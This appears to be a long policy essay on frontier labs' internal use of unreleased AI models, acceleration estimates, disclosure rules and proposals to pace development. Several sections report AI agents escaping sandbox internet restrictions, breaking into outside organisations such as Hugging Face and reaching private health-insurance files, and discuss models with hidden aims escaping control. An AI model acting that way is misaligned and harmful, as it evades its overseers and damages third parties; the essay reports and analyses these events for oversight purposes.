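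This suggests that the obstacles facing hospitals, law firms and taxi companies may hardly matter at the frontier. The argument has four steps:

1. A laboratory can put its own model to work without a customer, a licence or a public release.
2. It can use the model for AI research, which is the use that makes the next model more capable.
3. The more capable model speeds up research further, so capability accelerates.
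4. Nobody outside the laboratory has to change anything, so the rest of the economy can stand still in the meantime.

If all this is right, laboratories avoid the delays of deployment and adoption entirely. Economic growth would also be a less useful warning sign of danger, because capability would advance faster while growth lagged as far behind it as it does now.

### The scenario in *AI 2027*

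*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-writers published in April 2025, turns the argument into a month-by-month story. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models to be good at AI research above all. The scenario uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much the models help. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress (getting more from the same computing power) in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

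| Model | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | early 2026 | 1.5 | Released |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Internal only |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 | Internal, with a smaller version on sale in July |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | Internal only |

OpenBrain says it is keeping Agent-2 internal out of caution, but it also wants to focus on its own research. By September, Agent-4 makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, while customers have only the smaller version of Agent-3.

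The scenario allows for some limits. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but the pace of progress only quadruples because other parts of research can't keep up. The economy also changes somewhat, since companies almost stop hiring new programmers once the smaller Agent-3 is on sale.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim

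The most widely quoted figure is the share of *merged code*, or code accepted into a company's main programs, that is written by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts Claude's share at more than 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's headline puts it at over 90%, so the share may depend on what is counted. Either figure is a large change from August 2025, when Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and found that they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*).

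The share of merged code written by AI does not show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, and warns that this figure overstates the gain in productivity. The warning is sensible, because little of the extra code at other companies has reached users.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests one part of research by giving a model the code and data behind a published paper and asking it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always 15 months later. But a model that can reproduce results may still be unable to choose worthwhile research questions.

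Anthropic's *R&D Automation Index* tries to measure how independently Claude does the company's own research and development. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the work under human supervision as of August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings, which is a weakness. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates the trend and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation relies on a few months of data and assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate.

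If that 26% of the work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup has to come from Claude helping with work that people still lead.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern needs a lot of supervision. Help Net Security reported that month that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of that length, so if people still had to intervene in the same share of successes, the agents finished fewer than 18% of the tasks alone. Perhaps the intern does better on the well-defined tasks that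 OpenAI describes. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be a much bigger change.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

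METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the case depends on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR and Anthropic have published several estimates of the speed-up:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
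|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own estimate in its document on Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| AECI scores of models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Bot Mutiny suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration at Anthropic isn't real. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would also make the recent pace look faster. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate progress on messier work.

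METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Its interviews suggested that Anthropic's models speed up research mainly by assisting people, with a few signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

The estimate can't be compared directly with *AI 2027*, because METR's doubling includes progress from more computing power and the scenario's multiplier doesn't. Suppose that half of the earlier progress came from computing power and half from better algorithms, and that only the algorithmic half sped up. The pace of algorithmic progress would then have to triple for the overall pace to double. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the multiplier due to AI would be 2.6. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in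 early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic would be roughly on schedule. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic several months ahead, and the 2.6 may be too low because the calculation ignores the help that AI already gave before October 2025.

The public can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others speed up too. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own, although it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

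### Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's own conclusion in August was more cautious. Its public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. That version's central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also said the speed-up might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

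The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

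Earlier evidence was even weaker. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for its February risk report because its models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. By October, employees answering informal Slack polls estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the estimate employees had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, and in its 2025 trial, developers had believed that AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

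Ramez Naam interprets the evidence from inside the laboratories very differently from Mowshowitz. He compares *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart with the success of AI agents on real research tasks at OpenAI. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly than either forecast implied. He argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

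Naam's findings are compatible with METR's, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, which hasn't published data like OpenAI's. A company's models can improve twice as fast on benchmarks without becoming much better at messy research. But Naam's data are evidence against the extrapolation to a fully automated laboratory in 2027, since *AI 2027* depends on models doing real research. There is fairly good evidence that AI has sped up development at Anthropic, though the size of the speedup is uncertain, and much weaker evidence that it could soon replace the researchers. But as METR (2026) pointed out in May, AI could greatly speed up development without replacing them.

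### How far ahead the internal models are

The *internal-external gap* is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best publicly available one at the same date. METR's report charts AECI scores for both kinds of model at Anthropic. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* calculates the gap for each day from the arrival of an early Mythos Preview in late February 2026 to that of an unreleased "Model 4" in late September, and finds an average of about 5 points. Allowing for the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable raises the average to 5.4, and another adjustment lowers it to 4.5.

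AECI points can be converted to months because scores have risen roughly in a straight line for long periods. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous post about the same chart, uses a recent trend of 29 points a year. METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

| Average gap | At 29 points a year | At 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
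| 4.5 points | 1.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 5 points | 2.1 months | 4 months |
| 5.4 points | 2.2 months | 4.3 months |

The public was therefore about two months behind at Anthropic's current pace of progress, or about four months behind at its earlier pace. The choice of pace affects the estimate more than the details of Brinton's calculation do. By Naam's rule of thumb, 5 points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so Anthropic's staff would on average have been able to give a model tasks about twice as long as its customers could. This assumes that a point on Anthropic's version of the index equals a point on Epoch's.

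The gap also varies around its average, widening when a new internal model arrives and shrinking when the company releases a model. dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points above them, about three weeks of progress. Brinton's internal dates mark when most employees could use a model, so a smaller group may have had it earlier, but the public could also buy models from other companies.

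Counting unreleased models also affects whether progress appears to have accelerated. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. dprkay finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope also fits the data well, which would still be an acceleration, but smaller than METR's headline figure.

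### Delays inside the laboratory

Laboratories don't need an outsider's permission to use their own models, but they still have to wait for computing power and for people. Researchers run experiments on the same kinds of chips that run their AI assistants. If the supply of chips stays the same, a thousand extra assistants can propose more experiments than the laboratory can run.

A common simplification in economics shows how strongly this could limit progress. Let the speed of research be

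speed = labour^a × computing power^(1 − a)

where a measures how much labour matters. Suppose Anthropic's researchers really were 12 times as productive, and progress doubled while computing power grew as before. Then 12^a = 2, which gives a of about 0.28, and another doubling would require researchers to become 144 times as productive as they were without AI. If the real gain was only fourfold, a is 0.5, and a 16-fold gain would be enough. Exaggerated answers in staff polls would therefore make the shortage of computing power look more restrictive than it is. The comparison is rough, since the polls ask about work without any AI and METR's doubling starts from a period when researchers already had some.

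Anthropic also depends more on the outside economy than the first step of the argument suggests. It can use a model without customers, but it needs money for chips. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without this. In October it had roughly $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of its roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. The rest must come from investors or from customers who find the models useful. If the models' results in the wider economy disappoint for long, research inside the laboratory could slow too.

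People are another limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint inside Anthropic, which the company describes as an example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic could let Claude approve more changes, as other software companies have done, but a mistake in the code that trains or monitors a model may be harder to notice than a bug in an app. People also still choose the direction of research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes three futures and sees itself in the one where efficiency keeps rising but people remain in control. In the other two, progress stalls or AI reaches full recursive self-improvement.

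Security rules can delay internal use as well. Anthropic's own staff had to wait for a 24-hour check of Mythos Preview, though this was a very short delay compared with an FDA review. Many internal systems may have had less protection than public ones. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Laboratories may therefore adopt their own models quickly partly because they take fewer precautions, and stricter rules would slow them down.

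OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 shows that internal use can also stop. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then, according to the Press Trust of India, decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Agents do research through inference with tools, so the pause restricted the use of finished models as well as the training of new ones.

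The pause lasted only 11 days. If time horizons double every four months, an 11-day delay leaves them about 6% shorter than they would otherwise be. But the pause followed OpenAI's two-week pause in training after the break-in at Hugging Face, and such interruptions could become longer or more frequent if stronger agents are harder to contain. The argument's first step is therefore true of permission from outsiders, but that doesn't mean there is no delay.

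### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A laboratory can speed up its research with AI without setting off an acceleration that sustains itself. In a 2026 paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, Tom Cunningham and colleagues modelled whether the feedback from better AI to faster research could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. Better AI speeds up research, but further improvements may require more research because the easier ones are already done.

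A simple example shows why the balance matters. Suppose the first generation of a model takes 12 months to build, and each later generation requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The table gives the months needed for each generation, depending on how much faster each new model makes research:

| Generation | 1.25 times faster | 1.5 times faster | 2 times faster | 2 times faster, plus three months of checks |
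|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| 2nd | 14.4 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 3rd | 17.3 | 12 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| 4th | 20.7 | 12 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| 10th | 61.9 | 12 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

If each new model makes research 1.25 times faster, progress still slows down, even though AI helps more with each generation. If each new model doubles the speed, the generations come faster and faster, and in theory any number of them could fit into four years. Requiring three months of checks before a laboratory may use each new model would hardly affect the early generations, but no generation could then take less than three months. Small fixed delays that seem harmless now could therefore become the main limit on a very fast takeoff.

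The actual figures aren't known. METR found no evidence of strong diminishing returns, or of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in its current one. One year of faster progress, to which other causes contributed early on, doesn't show that progress will speed up again the next year. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that research could run into a bottleneck.

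### Why the gap to the outside world stays open

Even if all of a laboratory's researchers used each new model as soon as it was ready, hospitals would still have to wait for trials and payment rules, and law firms would still have to check citations. The laboratory would have closed the gap only for itself, and if its research then sped up, the gap would widen for everyone else.

The rates in Brinton's case give a rough estimate of how far behind a firm using year-old models is. If scores rise by 15 points a year and every 5 points doubles the 80% time horizon, the horizon doubles about three times a year, so the newest models have a horizon eight times as long as the firm's. At 29 points a year, the horizon doubles almost six times, and the newest models' horizon is about 56 times as long.

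The laboratories are also too small for their own use to raise national output much. If a company had 10,000 employees and AI made each of them 12 times as productive, it would gain the equivalent of 110,000 workers, less than 0.1% of the American workforce. Any large effect on the economy has to come from other people using what those employees make.

Some results of a laboratory's internal use of AI need little adoption by others. A mathematical proof from an unreleased model is a discovery once mathematicians have checked it, and Bun's users got more reliable software without learning anything new. Better internal research can also produce models that are easier to install or make fewer mistakes, which would shorten some delays outside the laboratory. But a drug that a model designs inside a laboratory still has to go through trials on patients.

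A model can cause harm despite these delays more easily than it can bring benefits. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, though Hugging Face had neither bought the model nor agreed to its use.

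## How late the public and governments learn what AI systems can do

The first outsider to learn what an AI agent can do may be a company it breaks into. Most people find out later, from an announcement, a leak or a news report. If capability grows quickly without people outside the laboratories seeing it happen, the result is a *hidden takeoff*.

The public learned that Claude Mythos Preview existed just 30 days after Anthropic's staff got the model, when Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft of a blog post on 26 March 2026. The draft called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". When Fortune asked, Anthropic acknowledged that it was testing a new model, and it announced the model in full 12 days later.

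### Intrusions by AI agents

It took longer for news of some break-ins to come out. In the table, a dash means that the date is unclear.

| Event | Developer knew | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breach three organisations during tests, from April 2026 | – | – | 30 July |
| A Gemini model enters three companies, May | – | – | September, when Google confirmed it |
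| An OpenAI agent reaches non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, 18 June | August | 10 September | – |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | – | 16 July, by Hugging Face |

OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia's government what its agent had done. The company itself found out sometime in August, after 44 to 74 days, and told the government 10 to 40 days later. Whichever day in August it found out, most of the delay came before then.

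In Google's case, three to five months passed between the intrusions and the confirmation. If Google knew in May, it kept quiet for months. If it found out in September, it didn't know all summer what its own model had done. That is arguably worse, because a company can't disclose or stop something it hasn't noticed.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach three days after the attack ended. OpenAI did not work out until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Detailed reports from OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood followed on 26 August.

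These cases don't show the typical delay, because the table leaves out intrusions that are still undetected or undisclosed. They are also only a rough guide to capability, because an agent may get in because it is very skilled or because the target was badly protected. Outsiders need the details to tell which.

### Mathematics from unreleased models

Developers announce discoveries much more readily than break-ins. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly published mathematical results from models that nobody else could use. In May, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Larger claims followed:

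| Announced | Result | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | OpenAI's Astra solves or makes progress on ten problems | A computer checked all ten proofs |
| 10 August | An unreleased Claude improves a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis | Two Anthropic mathematicians validated it, two outside experts examined it, and Claude wrote a version that a computer can check |
| 6 October | An unnamed OpenAI model produces 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results | About 42% of the main results have computer-checkable proofs |
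| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | Independent groups checked the whole proof by computer |

The computer checks use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

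Quartz (2026) reports that every step in the proofs of OpenAI's ten August results passed, which makes the results unusually well supported. OpenAI published them about a month before it began releasing Astra, so outsiders had good evidence of the model's mathematical ability before they could try it.

The October release is harder to judge. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI had warned that results without a Lean proof might contain mistakes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos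 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Some of the manuscripts are also very poorly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems.

Even if every manuscript turns out to be correct, the release won't show how reliable the model is. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant. Readers can't calculate the success rate by dividing the 372 groups by 4,000 (about 9%), because OpenAI left out lesser results and one group may answer several problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI also withheld the prompts and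 the model's name. In September, OpenAI had claimed more than 100 solved problems without naming them, so mathematicians couldn't check the claim for some weeks.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it, after checking four things:

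1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not some easier one.
4. Several proof checkers, including some by outside programmers, accepted the exported proof.

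These checks are unlikely to have all missed a mistake. However, the declaration covers only the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version. Nobody yet fully understands the argument, and no journal had published a readable account by December. Mathematicians are still examining a 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

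It is less certain how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His announcement didn't say which Claude he used, although International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) later described it as an internal version. Outsiders therefore know that a mathematician working with Claude can do this, but they don't know whether a customer could do it with a version on sale.

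The news came out quickly. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge finished the work late on a Sunday, asked Anthropic's chief executive about announcing it, and published it that Friday, one day after the company's shares went on sale. The listing may have delayed the news by a few days.

### What developers must disclose by law

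Three sets of rules deal with unreleased models, and none requires a developer to tell the public that such a model exists.

| | Internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
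| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's rules in its final version | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | The duties mainly cover models on the EU market, but companies that sign the code also describe how they use a model to develop others | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |

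California's law counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, so a public report on the model isn't due until then. Under separate rules for internal use, a developer sends summaries every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

The EU's rules are weaker on purely internal models, because most of the duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. A company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, so officials may hear of a model before customers do. But the AI Act may not cover a model that a laboratory builds only for its own research. The code of practice is voluntary, and companies that don't sign it can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

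In the Medicare case, OpenAI discovered the incident in August and gave notice on 10 September. That would have been at least a week late under New York's 72-hour rule, and on time under California's 15-day rule only if OpenAI had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. All these deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so none would have shortened the six weeks or more that passed before OpenAI noticed it.

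California's deadline probably didn't apply to the intrusion anyway. The law covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic damage, and some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. An agent that reaches private files may not cause any of these. Even a report filed promptly would have gone to an office in California, not to Australia's government.

### Proposals for more openness

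Researchers had asked for stronger rules before any of these events. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argued that the most advanced systems would first go to work inside the companies that built them, with almost nobody outside able to judge the risk. They worried about two things in particular. A model with hidden aims of its own might gain influence over the research that produces its successors, or a company might accumulate great power before democratic institutions noticed. They made five recommendations:

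- Developers should test a model for hidden aims before using it internally.
- They should decide who may use it, and for what.
- One team should manage internal use, and a separate board should supervise it.
- Developers should give cleared staff and relevant government agencies a report on each model's abilities and safeguards before they start using it.
- Developers and governments should prepare emergency plans together.

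The fourth would shorten the delay for governments the most, because it ties the report to first use instead of release. A government would have heard about Mythos Preview in February instead of learning about it from a leak in March. The public would still have waited, and the company would still be describing its own model. Stix and colleagues defend the general idea by noting that developers must follow safety rules when they handle dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, well before they sell anything.

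In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) recommend that the US government require companies to report on their most capable internal systems, including how they use these systems and protect them from theft. They also want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, to examine models earlier in development. Their main argument is about security. Internal models are the ones worth stealing, because a model is already months old by the time it is released. Competition discourages companies from fully protecting their internal models, because the strictest protection is expensive and slows research.

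A detailed report on a secret model could help a thief or a competitor. Delaney and Acharya want openness towards the government combined with better security. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since every additional reader is another possible source of a leak. Officials could limit the damage from a leak by asking what a model can do and what it has access to, without asking how the company built it.

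Delaney and Acharya's opening example also weakens their claim that the frontier is invisible. An OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard in the leading mathematics competition for school pupils, and the company didn't plan to release it for months. Outsiders knew about the model because OpenAI had announced the result. They couldn't test it or find out what else it could do, which is a real problem but a smaller one than knowing nothing about it.

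### What outside evaluators can see

Government institutes see more than the public, but only what companies give them. CAISI's tests are voluntary and usually come shortly before release, so they show little about the months when a company's own staff are already using the model. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with the safeguards against hacking switched off, according to The Next Web, which reveals more than a customer could find out. But the institute reported its results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

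Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks, can see how staff use a model as well as how it scores. METR's researchers at Anthropic could therefore form a view that no outside test would support, but the public received that view without much of the evidence behind it. In September Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The companies may not keep these promises, and evaluators may write a gentler report if the company can end their access.

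An evaluator can also miss an incident that the company hasn't noticed. OpenAI could not have told anyone about the Australian files in June because it didn't yet know about the incident. Closer monitoring of agents would have shortened the delay more than having another evaluator read OpenAI's reports.

### Not knowing about models that anyone can use

Better disclosure can't help people who don't know what existing products can do. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's thinking models in their first year, so most people's impression of ChatGPT came from weaker models, even though OpenAI had publicly described the stronger ones. Pollsters rarely measure how much people know about AI's capabilities. They tend to ask whether people worry about AI, and someone can be very worried or very relaxed without knowing what it can do.

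The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. It also asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, about the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that they gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. One surprise doesn't make a 10% forecast wrong, but these people follow the subject far more closely than ordinary voters or legislators do.

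Secrecy only partly explains their surprise. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased Claude had raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. Both may have been right about those techniques, but the proof came 102 days later. Anthropic had the model and still gave no hint that a proof was near, so access to a secret model doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

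There is less evidence about legislators. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that policymakers were "flying blind" about private models, but they cited no survey. A legislator who has never watched an agent write software needs a demonstration, which any company or university could arrange with a public model. One who has to decide on rules for models like Mythos Preview needs reports from the developer, because a demonstration with a public model wouldn't show what those models can do.

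People can also know about a result and disagree about what it means. Eliezer Yudkowsky said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. *Understanding AI* takes that possibility seriously but adds that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. METR's finding that models do much worse where no program can check the answer supports this caveat, since the program Lean can check every step of a proof.

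### How much growth a delay can hide

The strongest evidence against a hidden takeoff is how much developers publish. Anthropic issued a long system card for Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, even though the public couldn't buy it, and posted corrections the next day. OpenAI publishes how often its agents fail at its researchers' tasks. Companies that need investors and customers have good reason to publicize their best results. At Anthropic, at least, unreleased models have on average been only a few months ahead of public ones.

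But the same companies choose what to publish. They have less reason to publicise a failed test, an intrusion or a method that rivals could copy. Employees who spoke to Axios described internal models as harder to control than the public record suggests. Companies could also have less reason to publish in future. Delaney and Acharya expect them to keep a model to themselves once using it for research is worth more than selling it. That hasn't generally happened yet, partly because the companies need revenue from customers to buy chips.

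As of late 2026, outsiders know that unreleased AI models are stronger than released ones, roughly how much stronger they are on tests, and that development has probably sped up. They know much less about how the models behave inside AI companies or how fast research there is going.

The same delays would leave the public and governments further behind if progress were faster. With time horizons doubling every four months, the longest horizon grows by a factor of about 1.2 in the 30 days that Mythos Preview stayed secret, and by 1.6 in the 84 days that Australia waited. If horizons doubled every month, those factors would be about 2 and 7. At that rate, if a developer sent California a summary every three months, the models it described would have an eighth of the time horizon of the newest models by the time the next summary was due.

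## Whether the gap makes the transition safer, and the proposal to release models before reusing them

A developer can stay ahead of everyone else by using an unreleased model to build a stronger one. In late 2026, three people proposed limits on this practice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would make developers wait before reusing a new model in this way. Jacob Brinton, writing on the forum LessWrong, would make them release it first, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would require both. The choice between these rules depends largely on whether keeping the strongest models inside the laboratories makes people safer.

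### Waiting, releasing, or both

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that developers must slow the growth of capability so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

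On 30 November Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei accepts that AI will assist researchers and wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement. The waiting period would apply whether or not the company released the model, so the company could keep it from customers for the whole period and then start using it for research.

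Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the wait but wants the public to have the model during it. Under his proposal, a company could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. The company could take as long as it needed to build safeguards, and it would not have to release every model it trained. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to catch up.

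Brinton would let laboratories use a model in their research as soon as it is publicly released, but not before. He doesn't think this would slow AI enough on its own, but he considers it a clear rule that would cost the companies little revenue and preserve America's lead over China.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the rules differ. Anthropic's staff got the model on 24 February 2026, and the public could buy a comparable one, Fable 5, from 9 June. Counting from those dates, Anthropic could have begun using it to develop successors at these times:

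| Rule | Earliest date | Release required |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 24 February | No |
| A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has since adopted | 10 March | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | 25 April to 25 May | No |
| Brinton's rule | 9 June | Yes |
| Patel's rule | 7 September | Yes |

The dates are approximate. A wait would start when training ended, which was probably a little earlier, and the last date doesn't account for the weeks when Fable 5 was switched off. Anthropic would also have had a strong reason to release the model sooner if its own research had depended on it.

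That incentive is the purpose of both release rules, but it is also a weakness. At present a company can spend an extra month on safeguards while its researchers keep using the new model. Under Patel's or Brinton's rule, that month would also delay research, so the company might cut its work on safeguards short. A regulator would need the power to block a hasty release, which Amodei's proposed law would provide.

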